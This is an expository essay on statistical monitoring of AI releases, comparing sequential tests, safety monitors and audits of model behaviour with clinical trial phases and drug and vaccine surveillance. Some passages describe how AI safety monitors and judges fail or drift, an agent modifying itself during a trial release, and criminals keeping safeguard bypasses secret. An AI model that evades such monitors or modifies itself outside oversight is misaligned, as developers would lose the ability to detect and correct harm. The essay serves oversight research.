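Engineers were already using sequential tests to protect ordinary software when researchers began applying them to language models. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes Netflix's "canary" releases, small trial releases that serve as an early warning. A sequential test compares the trial version with the existing one and can stop the trial automatically.

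Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to detect changes in a language model's behaviour in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They trained three models further to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. The original and an altered version answered the same prompts, and a separate program scored the answers for toxicity. A small neural network learned from past scores how the two differed, then bet on the next batch. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. The test also has a tolerance setting that lets auditors ignore changes too small to matter.

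That test compares two fixed versions. A monitor that runs for months has to detect a change at an unknown date, and a long good record can delay detection. In the earlier example, a gambler who has seen five harms in 50,000 interactions has about one cent left. If the rate of harm then triples, that gambler needs about 61,000 more interactions on average to reach $20, compared with 26,000 for a gambler who starts with $1 at that point.

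Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, deal with this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation and adding up the winnings. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $1,000, false alarms come after at least 1,000 observations on average. (With real data this holds only approximately, because the monitor has to estimate normal behaviour from a sample. Thirty examples were enough in their experiments.)

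They tested the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on AI-drafted notes from rheumatology appointments and the doctors' edits to them. The data covered 60 days on either side of a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version had a language model propose plain yes-or-no questions about the notes. It wasn't the fastest in this test, but staff found it more useful because it indicated what had changed: doctors were less often restructuring the drafts or deleting irrelevant material. Many rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes, so a change that sets off an alarm isn't necessarily harmful.

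A monitor can also go wrong because its measuring instrument has changed. In Li's system, the judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. If its scores shift, the judge has changed, since the answers haven't. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. But this depends on checking the judge often enough. In a related test with fewer fixed answers and less frequent checks, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

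A simple alarm sometimes works as well as a sophisticated betting method. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to score the safety of individual answers and conversations as they unfolded. It compared a simple alarm threshold, set on labelled examples, with *E-valuator* (2025), a method based on e-values. The threshold caught a similar share of failures and caught them earlier. The quality of the safety scores mattered more than the choice of method. With a detector trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers, but with a general-purpose detector on another dataset they caught less than 80%.

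All evidence about a release also depends on the developer still running the model it tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preventing an agent from modifying itself during a trial release. It also requires an explicit stop condition and someone with authority to act on it.

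### Who has to prove what

Suppose that 10,000 interactions have produced two harms. We would expect one harm at the acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 and three at the unacceptable rate of 3 in 10,000. A $1 bet against the claim that the model is acceptable has grown to $1.22, while a $1 bet against the claim that it is unacceptable has shrunk to 82 cents. Both are far below $20, so the data haven't shown the model to be harmful or safe.

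A developer who assumes that the model is safe until shown harmful will widen the release, while one who assumes that it is harmful until shown safe will hold it back, even if they agree on the data, the two rates and the standard of evidence. The second developer needs about 16,000 more harmless interactions before widening the release. The first will continue unless about three more harms occur within the next 2,500 interactions.

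Wald's test is symmetric between the two claims, but it doesn't cover what should happen to everyone else while it is running. The developer can choose unequal error rates. If passing an unacceptable model is a much worse mistake than stopping an acceptable one, the developer could cut β from 5% to 0.5%. A release with no harms would then need about 26,200 interactions to pass, instead of 14,700.

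The starting assumption about a model's safety should probably depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Assuming a model is safe until shown harmful is reasonable for a hosted writing assistant that the developer can withdraw in minutes, but it is a poor rule for publishing a model's weights, because nobody could withdraw them once harm was shown.

Some recent methods put the burden of proof on the new model. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) keeps the old model unless the evidence shows that the new one is not meaningfully worse on any category of data. In its small studies on public data, no new model met this standard. Requiring strict proof from small tests can therefore block every upgrade, including good ones.

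*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a test in which a developer declares before training which kinds of input an update should affect. The old and new models then receive the same traffic, and the test certifies the update if the evidence shows that at most 5% of decisions outside the declared area have changed. Ordinary updates did badly. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers outside its area, but accuracy on those inputs rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a check on average accuracy would have missed these changes. When training also taught the new model to copy the old one's decisions on inputs outside that area, the test certified updates after a few hundred to a few thousand samples.

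This worked for multiple-choice decisions, but no update received a certificate for open-ended chat. Even without an update, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the model's replies. The certificate also covers change rather than harm, so a model that was already dangerous could pass.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test the claim that the model performs adequately for every sizeable group of inputs together with the claim that the auditor's search will find a group where it doesn't. An auditor can establish a failure at any time, sometimes with as few as 20 cases. But the researchers prove that until the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance, no valid test can do better than chance at showing that the search has failed. A pass also means little if the auditor searches badly. In the researchers' simulations, auditors using weak search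 strategies often passed faulty models.

### Many harms at once

A developer will want to watch for many harms, such as bad medical advice, fraud, self-harm and leaked personal data. With 100 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the measures, so each bet has to reach $2,000 instead of $20 to raise an alarm.

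A model that harms people in 3 of every 10,000 interactions would harm about 8 people on average before a single bet reached $20, and about 19 before it reached $2,000.

Adding all the harms together avoids the correction but can hide a problem. When Li worsened a model's answers on only one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the change, but one that pooled all topics never did.

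Averaging the e-values is a better compromise. The average of 100 bets reaches $20 whenever one of them reaches $2,000, so it catches everything that the Bonferroni correction catches. It can also reach $20 when several bets have grown moderately. The developer can give more weight to the worst harms. If the bet on deaths gets half the weight, it only has to reach $40 to set off the alarm by itself.

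For the gravest harms, one event can be enough to stop the release, as in the breakdown model. If an AI model should contribute to a death no more than once in 10 million interactions, and the developer fears a rate of once in 10,000, a single early death multiplies the winnings by 1,000, which is enough to stop the release.

### When a bandit chooses the users

When a bandit algorithm moves users towards whichever of two models seems better, it makes the comparison between them less precise. If it sends 9,500 of 10,000 users to the apparent winner, the comparison is only as precise as one with 1,900 users split evenly. A model that does badly early on by chance may also get too few users afterwards for later data to correct the error.

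Changing conditions can make the results misleading as well. Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe, with 1 harm per 10,000 interactions in the first week. In the second week, criminals share a trick that works on both, and the rate rises to 3. There are a million interactions each week, and the bandit gives the new model half of them in the first week and 90% in the second:

| | Old model | New model |
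|---|---|---|
| Harms in week 1 | 50 of 500,000 | 50 of 500,000 |
| Harms in week 2 | 30 of 100,000 | 270 of 900,000 |
| Overall rate per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The new model appears about 70% more harmful only because it had more users in the bad week. Comparing the models within each week or keeping the split of users between them constant removes the error.

An e-value that accounts for the changing split can still control false alarms, but it can't make up for the lack of data on a model that few users receive. A sensible compromise is to reserve a fixed share of users for each model, perhaps 20%, and let the bandit assign the rest. If a model might be seriously harming people, though, its reserved share is hard to justify for long, and a stopping rule should be able to cut it to zero.

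## What phased clinical trials do

Drug developers also have to expose people to a product to find out whether it is harmful. They limit the possible harm by testing each drug in phases. A small group takes it first, and a larger group takes it only if the results are good enough.

Researchers use each phase to answer a different question. The group sizes and the first set of pass rates below come from *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. The second set comes from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023.

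| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share that moves on (FDA) | Share that moves on (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much of the drug can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% | 47% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 28% |
| 3 | Does it benefit a particular group of patients? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 55% |
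| 4 | What happens after approval? | Several thousand | – | – | – |

The FDA and Chancellor differ on where drugs fail but agree on roughly how many do. By the FDA's figures, about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. In Chancellor's data, 6.7% reach the market. Most of the drugs that fail aren't dangerous. Many don't work, and Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for dropping a drug.

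Later phases are larger partly because finding rarer harms takes more people. In a phase 1 trial of 20 people, there is an 18% chance that at least one will have a side effect that affects 1 person in 100. If 1,500 people take the drug in phase 3, there is a 78% chance that at least one will have a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. Even rarer harms usually come to light only after approval.

The last step before approval has become easier to pass. The FDA's guide says a company needs two large controlled trials before it applies for approval, but Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that since 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval has been one. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* also describes a one-trial standard at the FDA. Under the usual statistical rules, a useless drug has at most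 a 1-in-40 chance of succeeding in one trial and at most a 1-in-1,600 chance of succeeding in two.

### Finding the dose

Phase 1 is the trial phase that most closely resembles the mathematics of safe exploration. Cancer researchers have traditionally looked for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, on the theory that higher doses kill more of the tumour. They start with a low dose and increase it from group to group.

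The simplest method is the 3+3 rule. Doctors treat three patients at a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of them reacts. Two severe reactions at any dose end the escalation. An imaginary trial might go like this:

| Dose | Severe reactions | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 0 of 3 | Increase the dose |
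| 20 mg | 0 of 3 | Increase the dose |
| 40 mg | 1 of 3 | Treat three more at 40 mg |
| 40 mg | 0 of 3, so 1 of 6 in all | Increase the dose |
| 60 mg | 2 of 3 | Stop, and recommend 40 mg |

The trial uses 15 patients and causes three severe reactions. Doctors can follow the rule without a statistician, but it makes many mistakes because each decision depends on at most six people. If a dose causes severe reactions in half of all patients, the rule still leads to a higher dose 17% of the time. If a dose causes them in only 20%, the rule stops raising the dose there 29% of the time.

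In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses the results from every dose. Researchers choose a target rate of severe reactions, say 25%, and start with a prior over curves relating dose to reaction rate. After each result they update the prior, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

Suppose there are only three possible curves, all equally likely at first:

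| Dose | Mild drug | Medium drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 40 mg | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 60 mg | 25% | 40% | 60% |

The average rate at 40 mg is exactly 25%, so the original method would give the first patient 40 mg, although there is a one-in-three chance that this dose is too high. Later versions usually start at the lowest dose and don't skip doses.

Another remedy is escalation with overdose control, which James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks introduced in 1998. It gives each patient the highest dose that satisfies

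$$P(\text{dose exceeds the highest tolerable dose} \mid \text{results so far}) \le \alpha,$$

where α is often 25%. Given the same results, the two methods would choose these doses:

| Results so far | Estimated reaction rate at 40 mg | Chance that 40 mg is too high | Continual reassessment | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% | 40 mg | 20 mg |
| 0 of 3 at 20 mg | 22% | 21% | 40 mg | 40 mg |
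| Then 1 of 3 at 40 mg | 24% | 26% | 40 mg | 20 mg |
| Then 0 of 3 at 40 mg | 20% | 12% | 40 mg | 40 mg |

After the last row, the 3+3 rule would move to 60 mg. The other two methods would stay at 40 mg, because there is a 53% chance that 60 mg is too high.

These dose-finding methods are bandit algorithms with a safety limit. The doses are the options, each patient is a round, and doctors see only what happens at the dose they gave. Because a higher dose is never safer, the result at one dose helps predict the results at others, as in SafeOpt. But SafeOpt excludes any setting that might plausibly be unsafe, while overdose control allows a 25% chance that the dose is too high. That risk is defensible for cancer patients with few other treatments, since too low a dose would leave the tumour untreated, but it would be much harder to defend for healthy volunteers.

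The FDA says in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) that the highest tolerable dose may be the wrong target for many modern cancer drugs. Some newer trial designs look for the best dose instead. An AI developer should probably look for the best level of freedom to give an agent, because the most that users can tolerate may be more than the agent needs.

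### Six volunteers in one morning

On 13 March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave an antibody called TGN1412 to humans for the first time. Six healthy men received it and two received a placebo, with infusions about ten minutes apart. The dose was 1/500 of one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within 90 minutes all six men had a violent immune reaction, and their organs then began to fail. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

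The reactions took about an hour to develop, and all six men had received the drug before anyone was seriously ill. If the researchers had treated one man and waited until the next day, they would have injured one person instead of six and learned almost as much. Even in this very small trial, they exposed people faster than they could detect harm.

According to MedPath, the changes that followed included staggered dosing and a new way to set the first dose. Researchers now often start from the smallest dose they expect to have any effect in humans, instead of relying on the largest dose that didn't harm animals. Applied Clinical Trials reports that an expert group also called for independent scientific advice before high-risk trials and for better access to information about unpublished trials, which would let companies learn from each other's accidents.

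### Protecting the participants and the evidence

In large trials, an independent monitoring board usually watches the results as they come in, rather than the company paying for the research. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that regulators and drug companies from several regions developed together, strongly recommends that only the board and a separate group of statisticians see the interim results for each treatment. The board then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. If the board recommends stopping, the company can see the key results and makes the final decision. Otherwise, the company learns only the recommendation.

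This separation protects patients from a company that might want to explain away early signs of harm. It also protects the evidence, because doctors who knew which treatment was ahead might enrol different patients or judge their symptoms differently.

Researchers also register a trial publicly before they enrol anyone, and state what they will measure. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. A team that measures enough outcomes of a useless drug will probably find one that looks like a real effect, a problem that also arises when monitoring many harms at once. Registration makes it harder to report only that outcome, or to hide a trial that went badly. But enforcement is imperfect. Kaplan found that, on average, results appeared later than the one-year limit set by US law.

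Participants have to consent after researchers tell them about the risks, and they can leave the trial later. The FDA can block a trial if the information for participants is misleading or the company hasn't told the agency enough about the risks.

Assigning people at random to what may be the worse treatment needs a justification beyond their consent. The usual one is equipoise, meaning honest uncertainty about which treatment is better. An individual doctor nearly always leans one way, so equipoise in one person's mind would rarely last. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that uncertainty in the expert community is what matters. On this view, a trial can continue after the evidence starts to favor one treatment, until that evidence would convince most experts.

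### Why confirmatory trials rarely use bandits

Researchers rarely assign more of the remaining patients in a phase 3 trial to a treatment when the evidence starts to favour it, although a bandit algorithm would.

One reason is that the gain for patients can be small. Suppose an old treatment fails 50% of the time and a new one fails 30% of the time. A trial that splits 200 patients evenly between them would have 80 failures on average. Giving 70% of the patients the new treatment would reduce that to 72, but the uneven split would make the comparison less precise. Matching the even trial's precision would take about 246 patients, with 89 failures. If the even trial instead ended at 200 patients and the next 46 all got the new treatment, those 246 patients would have 94 failures.

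The bandit therefore saves about five patients from treatment failure, and that estimate is generous because no algorithm can favour the better treatment from the start. But everyone outside the trial waits longer for the answer. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a rare disease, where the trial includes a large share of all patients, but it looks bad for a common one. An AI release usually resembles the common disease, with a few thousand early users and perhaps millions later.

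The FDA's draft focuses more on the risk of wrong conclusions, mainly from the distortion described earlier for AI models, which arises when conditions change at the same time as the split. The algorithm may also assign too few patients to a treatment that is slightly less effective but much safer. Anyone who learns how the split has changed can guess which treatment is doing better. A partial remedy is to change the split only once or a few times and to combine the results from each stage using weights fixed in advance.

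Defenders of adaptive trials think regulators are too suspicious of them. Berry Consultants, a firm that designs such trials, objects that the draft guideline portrays them as liable to produce less information, when only badly designed ones do. According to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026), drug companies complain that they would have to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. They have a point, because a fixed design can also be wasteful or expose too many people to a bad treatment. But a company that can change a trial midway has more ways to fool itself, so some extra scrutiny seems reasonable.

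The FDA warns that adaptive designs may be less appealing when people enrol much faster than their results arrive, because most participants will have been treated before there are results to adapt to. The warning applies especially well to AI, since a popular model could gain a million users before anyone knew how it had affected the first thousand.

The FDA is more open to Bayesian analysis, which doesn't have to involve changing the split. In its 2026 draft, a trial can succeed if

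$$P(d > a \mid \text{data}) > c,$$

where *d* is the size of the drug's benefit, *a* the smallest benefit that counts and *c* the required confidence. Researchers can set *c* so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time, the usual limit. If the FDA accepts the prior as a fair summary of earlier evidence, they can instead take the posterior at face value, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% chance of approving a useless drug. They can also choose the thresholds that minimise the expected loss from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones, which is close to how the breakdown model sets its cut-off.

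A prior can include results from an earlier trial. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, used phase 2 data this way in their phase 3 analysis, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. The FDA would want strong reasons to think the old data were relevant, and simulations of what happens if they are misleading. An AI developer might similarly count an older model's record in favour of its successor, but that record provides little evidence about abilities the older model lacked, which are often the new model's most worrying ones.

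### How well the comparison fits AI

Researchers in medical AI have adapted the phases of clinical trials. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, described a version for AI in health care and noted where it differs from drug testing. In 2025 You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed four phases for hospitals that adopt AI: safety, efficacy, effectiveness compared with an existing standard, and monitoring. The last two phases test whether a tool improves on what the hospital already does, and whether it continues to do so.

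AI models can also go through a phase that drugs lack, in which they run on real patients without affecting treatment. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting a kidney blockage in infants, which ran on new patients in real time while their doctors couldn't see its predictions. In earlier data, the model had ranked an infant with the blockage above one without it about 90% of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance, partly because the infants' ages and the image format had changed. After corrections, it rose to between 85% and 91%.

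A silent trial can't show how people will use a tool. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists on stored images but failed in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet made it reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

For general-purpose models, the comparison with drugs is weaker, though some parts of it hold up better than others.

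Giving more people access to an AI model is more like enrolling patients in a trial than raising the dose, because giving a drug to more people doesn't make it more toxic for each of them. Settings that suit SafeOpt, such as an agent's working hours or spending limit, are a closer match for the dose. Permissions can also create risks in combination. An agent may be safe when it can only read email or only make payments, but with both abilities it might pay a fraudulent invoice it receives.

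The analogy with clinical trials is weaker when it comes to who bears the risk. A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, who has agreed to the risk, whereas a victim of AI-assisted fraud has not agreed to it and can't withdraw. Users can also behave strategically, unlike diseases. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards might well keep it secret until the model is widely available.

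Trials also depend on a clear endpoint, such as survival after two years, which researchers measure in every participant. A medical chatbot can have such an endpoint, but a general assistant has thousands of uses, and a good result in one is little evidence about harm in another. Large amounts of test data also can't replace evidence from use. *From scanner to scalpel* points out that an algorithm may have trained on millions of past observations without any evidence from live clinical use, so we shouldn't judge its maturity by the number of patients.

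A drug also stays the same molecule throughout its trials, while developers update models constantly. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, think trials should allow these updates. In their "dynamic deployment", researchers test the whole system, including the model, its users and the method for updating it. They monitor its results continuously as it learns from patients' outcomes and doctors' feedback. Rosenthal et al. exclude some uses, and say the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots or systems that work without human supervision.

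They cite continual reassessment as a precedent, but it supports only part of their case. In a dose-finding trial, the choice of dose changes as results come in but the drug doesn't, so every earlier result is still evidence about the same drug. If the treatment changes, old results may no longer apply. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* raises the related danger that a mid-trial update could put patients at risk before anyone has validated it. A monitoring board would have to decide which updates are small enough for the old evidence to still apply and which should return the system to an earlier phase.

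Control groups are easier to arrange, because a developer can randomly give some users the new model and others the old one, often without telling them which they have. This works for harms to users, such as bad medical advice, but not for harms that spread, because people in the control group can read misinformation that the new model wrote. Randomising whole schools or towns would help with some of these harms, but not with those that spread across the internet.

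Reversibility and scale may be the most important differences between drug trials and AI releases. Stopping a drug doesn't heal the people it has injured, but it protects everyone else. The trial's size also limits the damage, since a phase 1 trial with 20 volunteers can seriously injure at most 20 people (unless the product is infectious). A model with 20 users could help one of them injure thousands. For that kind of harm, a small first phase makes a disaster less likely but doesn't limit its size, so screening early users matters more than how many there are.

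### An FDA for frontier models?

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment. Such proposals are attractive because a company would have to produce evidence of safety before selling its product, and someone outside the company could refuse approval.

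In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly, because the product to be approved is hard to define, many of the harms are deeply uncertain, and risks can spread from one user or company to others. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems. Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent harm that a model causes during its development or inside the company.

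Requiring approval doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a study of 521 medical AI devices approved by the FDA, which found that more than 40% had no clinical validation data.

Drug-style trials are also too slow for most AI models. The first three phases of drug testing take roughly two to seven years, and few models stay current for that long. A regulator could shorten the trials, but they would then miss harms that develop slowly. It could also approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The FDA already allows this for medical AI through "predetermined change control plans", which Rosenthal and colleagues welcome as a step towards systems that keep learning. Such a plan can cover expected updates, but an unexpected new ability would still need a new trial.

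## Surveillance after a drug or vaccine is approved

Suppose a new drug kills 1 in 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74% chance that none of them dies from it. If 10 million people take it after approval, about 1,000 will die from it. The trials would need about 30,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of including at least one such death, and one death would be weak evidence that the drug kills people, because people also die of other causes.

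Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a product for harms after its approval and sale.

### Ways of finding harms

The simplest method is to collect voluntary reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has made someone ill, but most never send one. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Severe reactions go unreported too. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels off, and only 4% of them were reported to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. So if a regulator receives 60 reports, there may have been 60 cases or 1,000. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without any trouble.

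Disproportionality analysis gets some use out of these reports anyway. It compares how often a reaction appears among the reports about one drug with how often it appears among the reports about all other drugs:

$$\text{reporting ratio} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}.$$

Here *a* is the number of reports of the reaction for this drug and *b* is the number of other reports for it, while *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a drug, including 20 of liver failure, and 500,000 reports about other drugs, including 2,500 of liver failure. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4, which is high enough to justify a closer look. Under-reporting doesn't distort the ratio if the same share of cases goes unreported for every drug and reaction. But a news story about one drug can prompt many reports, and a drug with several side effects can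 produce so many reports of one that the ratio for another looks unremarkable.

Linked health records provide the missing number of people exposed. The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of Americans. The insurers and hospitals keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on it and send back summaries. The FDA can then compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't, even if no doctor suspected that the drug caused harm.

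The FDA can also order a company to study a drug further after approval. Under a 2007 law, it can do this only if voluntary reports and linked records wouldn't be enough, and it can demand a clinical trial only if a less demanding study wouldn't be enough either.

### RotaShield: a rare harm found quickly

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. Before vaccines, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The FDA approved the first vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998.

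The trials had given weak evidence that the vaccine might cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Five of about 10,050 vaccinated infants developed it, compared with one of about 4,630 infants who got a placebo. If the vaccine had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 39% of the time. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that, in response, the authorities listed intussusception as a possible side effect on the package insert and added a search term for it to the American system for voluntary reports about vaccines.

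By 7 July 1999 the system had received 15 reports, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the rate without the vaccine at 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year, so chance alone would produce between 5 and 16 cases in the week after a dose. But because most cases usually go unreported, 15 reports suggested that the true number was well above that range. The authorities suspended vaccination that month, and a national study then confirmed the risk.

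By the time the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October, there were 101 confirmed cases. Vaccination had stopped in July, and the risk is highest 3 to 7 days after the first dose, so most of the other 86 infants had probably fallen ill before the suspension, though investigators hadn't yet heard of them.

The vaccine caused about one extra case in every 10,000 infants. To rule out a risk of that size, the makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each. Surveillance later found that these vaccines also cause intussusception, in 1 or 2 infants per 100,000 according to *Childhood Intussusception*, but both stayed in use. Even the enlarged trials were too small to detect this risk, because the roughly 35,000 infants vaccinated in each trial would be expected to have less than one extra case in total.

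Withdrawing RotaShield also had a downside. *Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that new vaccines took eight more years of research to reach licensing. The right stopping rule may differ between groups of users. Stopping was reasonable in the United States, where few children die of rotavirus. But in countries where the disease killed perhaps 1 child in 200, a vaccine that blocked the bowel of 1 in 10,000 might have saved many lives.

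### A sequential test for vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American project that links vaccination and medical records, later began testing for such harms every week. Its researchers first used Wald's sequential test, then developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. With MaxSPRT, they use whichever increase in risk best fits the data so far, instead of choosing an unacceptable rate in advance.

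Suppose researchers have observed *c* cases when the background rate would lead them to expect μ. If *c* is larger than μ, the test statistic is

$$c\,\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu),$$

and otherwise it is zero. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers calculate a critical value before surveillance starts and declare a signal as soon as the statistic passes it. For a 5% false-alarm rate, and surveillance that ends once 10 cases would be expected by chance, the critical value is about 3.47. This gives the following limits:

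| Cases observed | Signal if chance would explain fewer than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 cases |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 7.0 |

The test requires a defined outcome, a background rate and a count of people exposed. For RotaShield, the outcome could be a hospital diagnosis of intussusception within 14 days of the first dose. With a background rate of 37 per 100,000 infants a year, the middle of the range above, we would expect 0.4 cases by chance among 28,000 vaccinated infants. If the vaccine adds one case per 10,000 infants, we would expect about 3.2 in total. So the test would have a better than even chance of detecting the harm within the first 28,000 infants.

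That is fast only if the linked records cover enough people. If they include 3% of the country's infants, 28,000 infants in the system correspond to more than 900,000 nationwide, with about 93 extra cases among them. Voluntary reports have faults, but they come from the whole country.

A wrong background rate can also make the test unreliable. If researchers assume 18 cases per 100,000 a year and the true rate is 56, a harmless vaccine will typically trigger an alarm after about eight cases. The Datalink's researchers had a similar problem when they tried their method on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. They expected the older vaccine to cause more seizures, but the newer one appeared to cause more. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because the health organisations had got better at collecting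 data.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these tests assume that data from earlier looks stays the same, but hospitals and insurers may add or correct cases later.

### Rofecoxib: a common harm recognised late

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis that was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999. In June 2000 the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. About 0.5% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

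The trial had no placebo group, and its authors suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Scientists urged the FDA to require further safety trials, but *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* says that the agency required only precautions on the label. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes appeared there in April 2002.

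APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, ended the argument. It found 16 more heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients on the drug than on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Blocked bowel in infants | Heart attacks and strokes in adults |
| How common without the product | Rare | Common |
| Increase in risk | More than 30-fold, for a few days | Roughly double |
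| Extra cases | 1 per 10,000 | 16 per 1,000 |
| From approval to withdrawal | 13 months | 5 years and 4 months |

Rofecoxib's harm was about 160 times as frequent as RotaShield's, but getting the drug off the market took almost five times as long. A doctor who sees a blocked bowel in a baby vaccinated last week may well suspect the vaccine, but a doctor whose 70-year-old patient with arthritis has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Voluntary reports are therefore poor at revealing a rise in an already common event, and a comparison group is much more useful for this. The APPROVe trial, with only about 2,600 patients, settled a question that voluntary reports on a drug with more than 80 million users had left open.

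*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies those two findings, 16 per 1,000 and 80 million, to suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes. This estimate is probably too high, because many people took the drug for a much shorter time than the patients in the trial. But the early trials had largely excluded people with heart disease, who were at greater risk. In Western Australia, 69% of older patients on arthritis drugs were also taking heart medicines, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*.

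Surveillance was not the only cause of the delay. The FDA received VIGOR's results 13 months after approval, which is as long as the whole RotaShield episode lasted. By then the agency and the company had evidence of harm, but they accepted a reassuring explanation for it.

### What AI companies can count

A company that hosts its own model knows more about people's exposure to its product than any drug company does. Its logs can show how many people used the model, for how long and for what, and automatic classifiers can search the logs for dangerous answers, as far as the company's privacy commitments allow. But the logs cover only the conversation, so they may show that the model recommended ten times the right dose of a medicine without showing whether anybody took it. Sentinel can connect a prescription to a later hospital admission because both are in the same patient's records, but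 no comparable system connects a conversation to an injury.

A company could run MaxSPRT on what it does see, such as the number of dangerous answers, using the previous model's rate as the background rate. It would have to use the same classifier for both models, or the new model could look worse for the same reason the newer vaccine did.

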